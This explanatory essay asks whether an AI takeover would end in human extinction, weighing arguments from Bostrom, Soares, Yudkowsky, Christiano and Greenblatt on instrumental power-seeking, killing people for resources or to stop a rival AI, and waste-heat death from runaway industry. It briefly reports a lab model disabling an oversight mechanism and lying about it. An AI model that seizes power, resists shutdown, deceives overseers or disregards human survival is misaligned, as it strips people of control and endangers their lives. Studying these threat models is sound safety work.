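# Would a Rogue AI's Dominance Mean Human Extinction, and How Much Should Scenarios Say About the End?

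## What dominance, disempowerment and extinction mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain effectively all power on Earth and people cannot take it back. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had each voiced a version of this worry by the mid-1960s. Many people who warn about a takeover today also believe it would kill everyone, and perhaps most other life. That is a separate claim, because an AI could gain all power and leave people alive. Whether it would leave them alive depends on its goals and on whether living people got in the way.

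Such warnings often take the form of a scenario, a step-by-step or dated story of how events could go, offered as an illustration or a forecast. The endgame is the part of a scenario after humans can no longer win, including what happens to them.

### The terms

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that no human group controls. This definition excludes misuse, such as a dictator ruling through an obedient AI, because the danger then comes from the dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, treat the dangers of misalignment and misuse as separate and partly in tension, since an AI that reliably pursues human goals is what a malicious human would need. News coverage uses the term more loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, says a rogue AI could develop weapons "for nefarious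 actors", which would make it a tool of those actors and not rogue in the sense used here.

Dominance, or takeover, means that AI systems hold effectively all power and humans cannot reverse this. Loss of control is a weaker condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for any case where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that nobody could delete from the world's computers would fit that description even if it didn't govern anything.

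Disempowerment means that humans lose control of their collective future, whether or not they stay alive. Every takeover disempowers people, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that they can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, skills may decay after long reliance on AI assistance, or organisations may cut staff they wrongly assume AI can replace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that disempowered people might be numerous and materially well off. It counts disempowerment as a disaster on the scale of extinction only if the loss is permanent and no realistic way back remains.

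Extinction means that no living humans remain. A catastrophe that killed billions but left some survivors would not meet this definition, and even if the survivors could not have children, extinction would come only when the last of them died. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a process capable of wrecking the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to eliminate everyone. Unlike an ordinary disaster, a dominant AI could search for survivors, but it would need a reason to do so.

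The broadest term is existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It sounds like a synonym for extinction and has never been one. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the idea into wide use, classed a risk as "terminal" if it leaves its targets annihilated or irreversibly crippled; the examples for a single person that Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, gave include a lifetime prison sentence alongside death. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later divided the field into four classes:

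- human extinction before technological maturity, meaning before economic productivity and control over nature come close to their feasible maximum
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches that maturity
- flawed realization, where humanity reaches it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair
- subsequent ruination, where a good start goes permanently wrong later

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter list in *The Precipice* (2020): a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization continues with little or no value.

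Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a rogue AI. If an AI killed every person and went on to build an advanced civilization, his scheme, read literally, would not classify this as human extinction. It would probably count as a flawed realization, since one of Bostrom's examples is a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe at all from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient, or create large numbers of other beings who live well. So "existential catastrophe" does not imply that everyone is dead, and on these two accounts the reverse doesn't hold either. Defining extinction biologically, as no living *Homo sapiens*, avoids this ambiguity.

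### A ladder of outcomes

A takeover could have many outcomes between business as usual and a dead planet. The table lists outcomes roughly from mildest to worst.

| Outcome after a takeover | Who is left | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| People live on without power | A large population | No |
| People live in a confined reserve | A limited population | No |
| Only uploads or stored brains remain | No living humans | Yes, though some authors count this as survival |
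| A few captives remain | A handful of people | No |
| All humans die | Other species only | Yes |
| Most life dies | Little or nothing | Yes |

An upload is a software copy of a person's mind. Whether a world of uploads is better than a world with a few living captives depends on whether a copy is a person, so the last column is not in strict order from no to yes. If two authors expect the same events but only one thinks of uploads as people, that author can predict "survival" while the other predicts extinction.

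The table also doesn't show how many people die during a takeover. A takeover that killed half the world's population and then left the rest alone would still belong in the top row. Predicting that most people will die is therefore different from predicting extinction.

Humanity could survive and still have a bad future. Bostrom gives the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused, which he says almost everyone would call an existential catastrophe if it lasted. (How much better it is to live without power than to die is a separate dispute.) The bottom row matters because, as Bostrom observes, a new intelligent species might in principle evolve after humans, and this is less likely if the great apes and our other close relatives die too.

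### Possible, likely or certain

Three claims often appear together in this debate: that a takeover could lead to extinction, that it probably would, and that it must.

Much careful academic writing claims only that an AI takeover could lead to extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that losing control to agents far more intelligent than people "could endanger our very survival". One coherent path from takeover to extinction is enough to defend that claim. Anyone who claims that extinction is likely must also weigh that path against all the others on the ladder. The claim that takeover must end in extinction is the easiest to refute, because a single realistic takeover that leaves some people alive is a counterexample.

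In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing advocates of halting the development of superhuman AI, come close to the strongest claim. According to the critical post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, they hold that building such AI almost guarantees everyone's death, and that this is about as obvious as the fact that a human would lose at chess to the program Stockfish. The chess comparison is a reason to think the AI would win, but it gives no evidence about what the AI would do with humans afterwards.

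A little probability keeps the parts separate. Write *T* for a takeover and *E* for extinction within some fixed period. Then

$$P(E) = P(T)\,P(E \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(E \mid \text{not } T)$$

The factor $P(E \mid T)$ is the chance of extinction given that a takeover has happened. Any probability that assumes a takeover is a conditional estimate. The second term of the sum covers routes to extinction without a takeover, such as people using AI to kill on a vast scale.

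Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20%, the chance that a takeover ends in extinction at 50%, and the chance of extinction if there is no takeover at 2.5%. The chance of extinction through takeover is then 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, and the chance of extinction without one is 0.80 × 0.025, or 2%, for a total of 12%. Someone else who accepts the other estimates but thinks a takeover always kills everyone would arrive at 22%. Their extinction estimates differ by ten percentage points, even though they agree on the chance of a takeover.

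It also follows that anyone who is 95% sure of extinction through a takeover must be at least 95% sure that the takeover will happen and at least 95% sure that it would kill everyone if it did. Estimates of extinction also have to state the period they cover. Greaves points out that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity, so over an unlimited period everyone's probability of extinction would be 1.

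Public discussion squeezes all this into one number, "p(doom)". Axios explains it as shorthand for somebody's guess at how likely AI is to bring about an existential catastrophe or some other kind of doomsday, and warns that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. It then gives a run of estimates under a headline about AI killing us all: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's range is for "a catastrophic outcome", which need not involve anyone's death. In terms of the sum above, one person's figure may be close to $P(T)$ and the next person's close to $P(E)$, so ranking them from gloomy to cheerful makes little sense. (Hinton himself calls such figures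 wild guesses.)

The ambiguity can distort how readers understand even one person's views. In a 2023 podcast, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at up to about 50%. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10–20%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50% figure in its headline. Readers who took that as his probability of a takeover had a number 2.5 to 5 times his actual estimate.

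Clearer definitions would not settle the argument, though. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast; 209 of the conclusions concerned existential risk. Guests on opposing sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Across all topics in the interviews, however, speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with roughly 9% of their factual ones, so people may argue at length about a forecast without having said what is being forecast.

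### Why anyone expects a takeover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current AI systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, which would require them to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. A system would also need a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The early signs come from laboratories, where one model, instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

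That assessment is based on evidence from before December 2025, and part of it is now out of date. The experts found that the length of tasks AI agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it more than triples in a year. Axios still relied on the overall conclusion in September 2026.

The experts also report disagreement over whether loss of control could end in human extinction. Those who find it implausible argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both arguments are reasons to expect no takeover, but they don't address what would happen to people after one.

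The case that a sufficiently capable AI might try to take over rests on two ideas. The first is the orthogonality thesis, named by Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving goals, could go with almost any goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that illustrates this. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it was pursuing the wrong target. The thesis is about which goals an AI could have. It doesn't imply that a trained AI will have goals alien to ours, and it is compatible with any attitude to people. Much of the later argument depends on two of these attitudes. An AI is indifferent if it gives no weight, for or against, to whether people live. It has slight concern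 if it gives their survival a tiny but non-zero weight, such as a billionth of its resources.

The other idea is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. Certain intermediate steps tend to help an agent whatever its final goal is. Gaining resources and power usually makes success more likely. So does preventing people from shutting the agent down or changing its goals, since either would stop it from finishing what it started. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that an AI capable of dominating humanity could pursue its goal without interference once people were out of power. A very wide range of goals would therefore give it a reason to disempower people, even if it did not hate them.

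Philosophers have raised two objections to this argument. Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power is worth seeking only if it is more useful than moderate power once the drawbacks are counted, and for many goals it may not be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that disempowering people would have few drawbacks for a vastly superior AI, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more resources are always of some use. The second objection is that a trained AI may act on a mix of competing habits and never maximise anything. They reply that any generally intelligent system will be able to plan, and so can recognise that power is useful. Neither reply is a proof, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible on present evidence. I find the reply about planning stronger, because the one about drawbacks assumes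 an AI so far ahead that resistance hardly matters.

Even if both replies succeed, they establish only a motive for taking power. People who have lost all power can no longer switch the AI off, so it would need another motive for killing them, such as a use for the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

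## Why an AI indifferent to people would be expected to kill them

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, offers two such motives: people take up resources, and people might build a competitor. The post is a short series of questions and answers about an AI that is truly indifferent to people and to sentient life in general, and Soares says that none of it is new. The argument comes to five premises and a conclusion:

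1. The AI is indifferent to whether people live.
2. It can achieve its goals better or faster with more matter and energy.
3. People and the rest of the biosphere contain matter and energy that the AI could use, and they live off sunlight and land that it could also use.
4. People who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might build another, which could compete with the first.
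5. Getting rid of people costs the AI less than it gains by doing so.
6. So the AI gets rid of them.

Soares relies on the premise about the resources required, though he never states it explicitly. One objection is that the rest of the universe holds far more energy than Earth's living things do. He replies that the AI can harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun, provided the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it uses. He also thinks either motive would be enough on its own.

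The reasoning is valid. An agent that cares nothing about people weighs only its own gains and losses, so it would kill them if doing so left it even slightly better off. It is harder to say whether the premises are true.

### Atoms, cows and horses

The best-known version of the resource argument is a line from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Soares quotes. It says that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that had molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system.

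The idea that an AI might kill people for their atoms dates back to at least March 1999, when Billy Brown doubted on a mailing list that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if it were better off with our atoms, "however slightly", we could all be dead. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Brown (1999) answered that such a mind would invent its own ethics first.

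Human bodies are a trivial source of atoms, though the line, taken literally, suggests that the AI would want them. Yudkowsky later added that an AI gives something up by leaving people alive. His example, in a list of claims quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Most of what it would give up is the use of whatever keeps people alive. Soares, who warns that he is working from memory, says that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. On that figure, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on the same ground, and the AI could do it only once, while the sunlight would continue.

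One objection is that humans have complete power over cows and haven't wiped them out. Soares answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful than a cow, and that their numbers might fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat. Horse numbers did fall sharply once people had cars, and the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around. An AI wouldn't kill people either if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever else it could make from them. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that being useful won't save us. *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

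Cows and horses are imperfect parallels for people under an indifferent AI, though, because humans use cows and care about horses. The many wild species that hardly anyone uses or thinks about are a closer parallel. Humans drove some of them extinct without meaning to, often by taking over their habitat, while others survive where farms and cities haven't reached. If people were in that position, their survival would depend on how far the AI's industry spread.

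### Death as a by-product

Several writers now expect that people would die as a by-product of very fast growth in AI-run factories, energy use and computing after a takeover. Soares had suggested that the AI might enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, and that Earth would then freeze. Christiano replied under the post that rapid industrialization would wreck Earth's climate, and that this was more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks that if AIs had effectively all power and no reason to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a result of this industrial growth. Soares also said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that we "tend to die as a side effect".

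This version needs less exotic technology, because industrial expansion requires only factories, though a great many of them. Another commenter on Soares's post objected that taking people apart for their atoms depends on extremely efficient nanotechnology, which may never be possible.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, estimate that once robots can do all physical work, including building more robots, their number might at first double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. One of the paper's methods compares the yearly output of American manufacturing with the value of the factories and machines that produce it, a ratio of roughly one to two. If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this to a year or less. They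 also expect growth to speed up as production gets cheaper with experience. The upper limit they suggest is a doubling every few days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026) also gives a doubling time of roughly a year, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Davidson and Hadshar did their work at Forethought too.

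Waste heat gives a rough idea of how much of this growth people could live through. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. (Nachtrieb and Smith, whose analysis DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses, call this the Kelvin limit on the growth of AI data centres.)

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) examines how long a civilization with growing energy use could keep its planet habitable, and it provides the inputs for a worked example. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages to a quarter of that over the whole globe. Earth reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the rest, about $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts. That is about 6,000 times, or $2^{12.6}$ times, humanity's average energy use in 2022, which was about $2\times10^{13}$ watts. Waste heat would therefore match absorbed sunlight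 after about 13 doublings of energy use, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year.

To find the warming, use the fact that a body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Let $T_0$ be today's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), $F$ the absorbed sunlight and $Q$ the waste heat. Then

$$T = T_0\left(1+\frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4}$$

When $Q$ equals $F$, the temperature rises by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19. That is a warming of roughly 54 °C, to an average of 69 °C.

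The table gives the results of the same formula for other amounts of warming. The last column is based on growth of 2.3% a year, the rate the physicist Tom Murphy uses in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) because it multiplies energy use by ten every century.

| Warming | What happens | Doublings from today's energy use | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9 | 280 |
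| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 10 | 310 |
| 42 °C | Earth may start to lose its water | 12 | 370 |
| 54 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 12.6 | 380 |
| 85 °C | Water boils at the surface | 13.4 | 410 |

Balbi and Lingam take the first three thresholds from earlier research. The bottom row agrees with Murphy, who writes in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that water would boil in a little over 400 years. So the literature on waste heat supports the figures in the example. Its timescales are centuries long because they are based on human growth rates, with one doubling about every 30 years.

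If anything, the formula understates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to industrial regions that a climate model had already simulated, it gave 0.36 degrees, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in the simulation. The formula also leaves out changes to the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat.

The 13 years are less certain than the 13 doublings because they assume that the AI starts out controlling all of today's energy use. If it started with a thousandth of that, it would need ten more doublings.

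Murphy meant to show that growth can't continue. He calls the assumptions behind his calculation "deeply flawed" and says that this is the point. An AI's growth on Earth would also have to stop, presumably at a limit set by its own machines, since computers need cooling. But people need the growth to stop by about the tenth doubling, and an indifferent AI has no reason to stop by then.

How much the planet warms also depends on the source of the energy. Sunlight that reaches the ground turns into heat anyway, so solar panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that the surface would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, covering the entire Earth with perfectly black panels would add about 27 degrees, half as much as in the worked example. People would have starved long before that because the panels would have taken the land used to grow food. Murphy calculates that panels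 of 20% efficiency on all the world's land would supply about 7,000 terawatts, which is fewer than nine doublings from today's energy use, and asks where we would grow food (his post also appears on Resilience as *Galactic-scale energy*).

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which robots acquire legal rights, jobs and votes by ordinary means until they dominate the economy. In one region after another, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farming, and most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the end of agriculture. Nobody in the story sets out to exterminate humanity, although the machines kill some violent protesters "as pests".

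An AI could instead move its industry into space, where waste heat would not warm Earth. It would probably still build up on Earth first, because the existing factories and mines are here. If it later enclosed the Sun, people could freeze because less sunlight would reach Earth.

These processes can kill people without being aimed at them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, considers people in remote places who pose no threat and whom an AI might never bother to hunt. They would still face the side effects of an industry that keeps spreading, so there would be no safe distance from it. Some people might hold out in cooled shelters, but they would depend on power and spare parts from an economy they no longer control.

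### Other life

Very little of this is specific to people. Forests and fish also need sunlight, water and a tolerable temperature, so Soares expects an indifferent AI to destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. The AI's growing industry would still compete for light and land after humans were gone, so nature would have less chance to recover than it might after a nuclear war.

Heat would not kill everything, so "most life" is a more defensible claim than "all life." Some microbes live in near-boiling springs or deep underground and would long outlast any animal. Sterilizing the planet would require something more, such as dismantling it for materials.

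Whether other species would die too depends on the AI's motive. An AI that killed people only because they might build a rival would have no reason to kill whales, which can't build one. If it then did not expand, humans would be extinct but much of nature could survive. The prediction that most life will die therefore depends on the AI expanding, and is no more likely than that expansion.

### Would every AI want to expand?

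Waste heat becomes deadly only if an AI uses hundreds of times more energy than humanity does today. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives both a simple and a technical answer to the hope that an AI might be "easygoing" and stop at a few gigawatts.

If an AI wanted so little that it escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training for that rewards persistence. Yudkowsky's example is a security test of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When the system it was supposed to break into failed to start, the model found a misconfigured part of the test equipment, launched a new copy of the target, and made the copy output the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but an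 AI could be just as persistent without wanting ever more energy. Also, after a takeover, no developer could replace an AI that wanted little.

An AI content with "good enough" may not stay that way, because building a more ambitious successor could itself be a good-enough way to reach its goals. Those goals neither rule this out nor favour it. Yudkowsky makes the better argument that an AI may have a hundred different wants, and only one has to be open-ended for the AI to have some use for more energy.

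An AI that had taken over would presumably be ambitious, though it might have seized power only to keep anyone from switching it off, and then have little use for more factories. Greenblatt accepts that some AIs might not care about fast expansion or might dislike change, but thinks this makes little difference to the outcome. If several AIs share power and some want to expand, they will, unless the others agree on limits with them or fight to impose limits. Even AIs that didn't expand quickly might kill people as a side effect of something else they were doing.

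Christiano puts even more weight on competition. He argues that being a few days faster is worth almost nothing to AI systems as a whole, but in a conflict it could win one of them a much larger share of everything. In 2023 he considered this the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that AI would try to expand if many AIs compete, but much less so if a single dominant AI has modest goals.

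### Would people still be a threat?

Even an AI with modest goals could kill people to prevent them from building a rival. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every secret attempt to build a second superintelligence, especially if they were working to subvert the monitoring.

The risk that people might build a rival AI is the weaker motive for killing them. After a complete takeover, the AI would control the chip factories and data centres needed to build a rival, so it could remove most of the danger by keeping people away from them. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could make the threat from humanity negligible with a trivial share of its resources. Another commenter on the post thinks that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people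 alive.

Even if guarding against people took few resources, a wholly indifferent AI would still have a motive to kill them, because it would consider those resources wasted. This motive matters most while the AI's hold on power is insecure. Greenblatt says that an AI in this position, without total dominance, might improve its odds of keeping power by killing most people.

### Total indifference

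All of this assumes that the AI gives people no weight. Christiano complained that Soares had not engaged with what Christiano called "the crux of the issue", whether an AI would care a tiny amount about humanity. Soares replied that he had meant only to explain why an utterly indifferent AI would kill people. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, but he didn't argue for that in the post. He acknowledged that to show AI will probably kill us all, his argument also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about us at all.

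## What it would cost to spare people, and how little concern would be enough

Christiano's main objection to the extinction claim, which he posted as a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that an AI with even a faint wish for people to live would probably spare them, because it would gain so little by killing them. He guesses that killing everyone would leave it with between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, which would still be reason enough for a totally indifferent AI to do it.

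He reaches this figure by considering the motives for killing people. The largest is speed, since he thinks keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's industrial growth by closer to a month than a year. The delay would be hours or days under the much faster growth that he associates with Soares and Yudkowsky, which he finds implausible. He considers the energy from burning the biosphere negligible by comparison, and estimates that guarding against people would take much less than a trillionth of a strong AI's resources.

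An AI would have so little to gain from killing people that almost any concern for them would be enough for it to spare them, but an AI that slightly wanted people dead would kill them. Christiano points out that humans would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for humanity as a whole, on many things. He thinks most societies would pay more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

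Christiano still thinks an AI might kill people to win a conflict, because it was too weak to control them any other way, or because it wanted something incompatible with their survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI that cares nothing about people and kills them for resources.

### The price of a delay

Most people in this debate imagine an AI that wants to spread through the universe. For such an AI, a month's delay is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, and the loss is easy to estimate.

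Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies are already out of reach, even for light that leaves today. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least $10^{21}$ stars. Light that leaves a year later will reach about one light year less far, measured by today's distances. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, a delay of $t$ years loses a share of roughly

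$$\frac{3t}{16.5\times10^{9}}$$

or 1 part in 5.5 billion for each year.

| Delay | Share of the affectable universe lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 2 trillion | 500 million |
| One month | 1 in 66 billion | 15 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 180 billion |
| Three years | 1 in 1.8 billion | 550 billion |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years, which includes the month he had in mind.

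Bostrom (2003) reached a similar result when he asked how fast humanity should try to settle space. He wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A one-year delay must then lose less than a billionth of the future's total value. Bostrom was explaining why humans should put safety ahead of speed, but the same arithmetic applies to any AI with equally large aims and equal patience.

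In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt ranks three ways to spare people by how much the AI would give up. It would give up the most by preserving Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic environmental damage. He estimates that this would take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and in a later discussion he put the delay to its expansion at under three years and probably under one. The AI would give up less by keeping people in shelters. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, pause if necessary while it moved people in, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month. The AI would give up the least by keeping people only as uploads, which would take perhaps a trillionth of the total. He later added that uploads might save little compared with shelters, because the AI would still have to round people up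 and scan them before they died.

The resources needed to support people hardly matter. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose much less by giving humans an entire star after a few decades than it would from the initial delay. On security, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that once AIs are far enough ahead, the superintelligent infrastructure needed to look after people would use only a fraction of the resources already set aside for them. It adds that the AIs must care enough that extinction isn't the obvious choice even when avoiding it takes a trivial amount of resources.

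An AI could spare people without sparing anything else. Greenblatt notes that an AI with extremely slight concern for humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. The prediction that most life will die can therefore come true even if the prediction that all humans will die is false.

### Asking a rich man for $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against a simpler case for optimism, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large that they will have no use for our planet.

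Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap and give up the sunlight that passes through. If $R$ is Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2}\approx4.5\times10^{-10}$$

Only a tiny share of the Sun's light reaches Earth. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion when Yudkowsky made the comparison, is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI likewise would not give up Earth's sunlight merely because it would lose so little.

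*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that keeping forty-one stones in your house would cost you almost nothing, but you almost certainly don't do it. Most people don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill either. Leaving a gap in the AI's solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would also take some engineering. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so the gap would not naturally stay in line with the planet. The collectors' infrared radiation would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

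Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. It would have been correct to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. A third thought that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

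The defence is that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, which don't include you. A commenter imagined a future AI asking why humans should get a planet when every earlier AI model has an equally good claim, and reminding them how little they did for the Neanderthals. Others replied that humans are a special case because they built the AI. Humans also already exist, so an AI that takes over has to decide what happens to them, whereas it never has to consider most other uses of its resources.

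Yudkowsky had limited the analogy from the start to goals in which the rich man has no interest. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion, and there are far more possible things than that. On this narrow reading the analogy works, and it defeats the argument from size alone. But it doesn't apply to Christiano's question, which is about an AI with a little interest in people.

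Yudkowsky also asks why the solar system would need to be large if an AI did care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone's body could run on 800 gigawatts, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. But the size matters a great deal if the AI cares only slightly. If it had only the sunlight Earth absorbs and used a billionth of it for people, it could power about 1.2 million human bodies. If it had the Sun's whole output, a billionth would be twice what it needed to leave Earth all its present sunlight.

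### A small weight and a small share

An AI might prefer a world with people in it to an otherwise identical world without them, and still kill them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to valuing peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Someone with those preferences would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless they also valued variety. An AI that slightly valued human survival might likewise devote no resources to it, because there would always be something it wanted more.

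The table above shows why this is a serious problem. A month's delay loses only 1 part in 66 billion of the affectable universe, but that is still 15 billion stars. An AI that cares about people in proportion to its wealth would accept the delay because the share is so small. An AI that places a fixed value on human survival would compare that value with what it could do with 15 billion stars. If every galaxy had ten times as many stars, the share would stay the same and the first AI would still spare people, but the delay would lose ten times as many stars and the second AI might no longer think people were worth it.

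A commenter on *The Sun is big* made a similar point about prices. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival, but in an economy that is rapidly taking Earth apart, air, food and a protected place to live would cost much more than that.

Greenblatt replied to the fruit argument that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned purely with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people who happened to be using some of it. His critic agreed that many humans care the way Greenblatt describes, but doubted that this was a good model of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward.

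Under Greenblatt's definition, slight concern is almost automatically enough for an AI to spare people. The claim that an AI would have this kind of concern still needs evidence, and a stated preference for people existing over not existing, other things being equal, would not be enough to show it.

### Concern for the people who actually exist

In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that even slight concern would be very hard to achieve. They say an AI with some humanlike values is very different from an AI with all human values at a low weight. The AI's preferences would affect one another. Humans who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too.

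Even an AI that spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want" could interpret that goal in many ways. It might grant every wish within an energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might digitize everyone and leave them in a simulation, where the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator.

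Yudkowsky and Soares give seven such examples, which they say are not predictions. Living humans remain in four of them. The examples are good evidence that slight concern would not guarantee a future worth having, but weaker evidence for extinction, because many ways of caring badly about people still involve keeping some of them alive.

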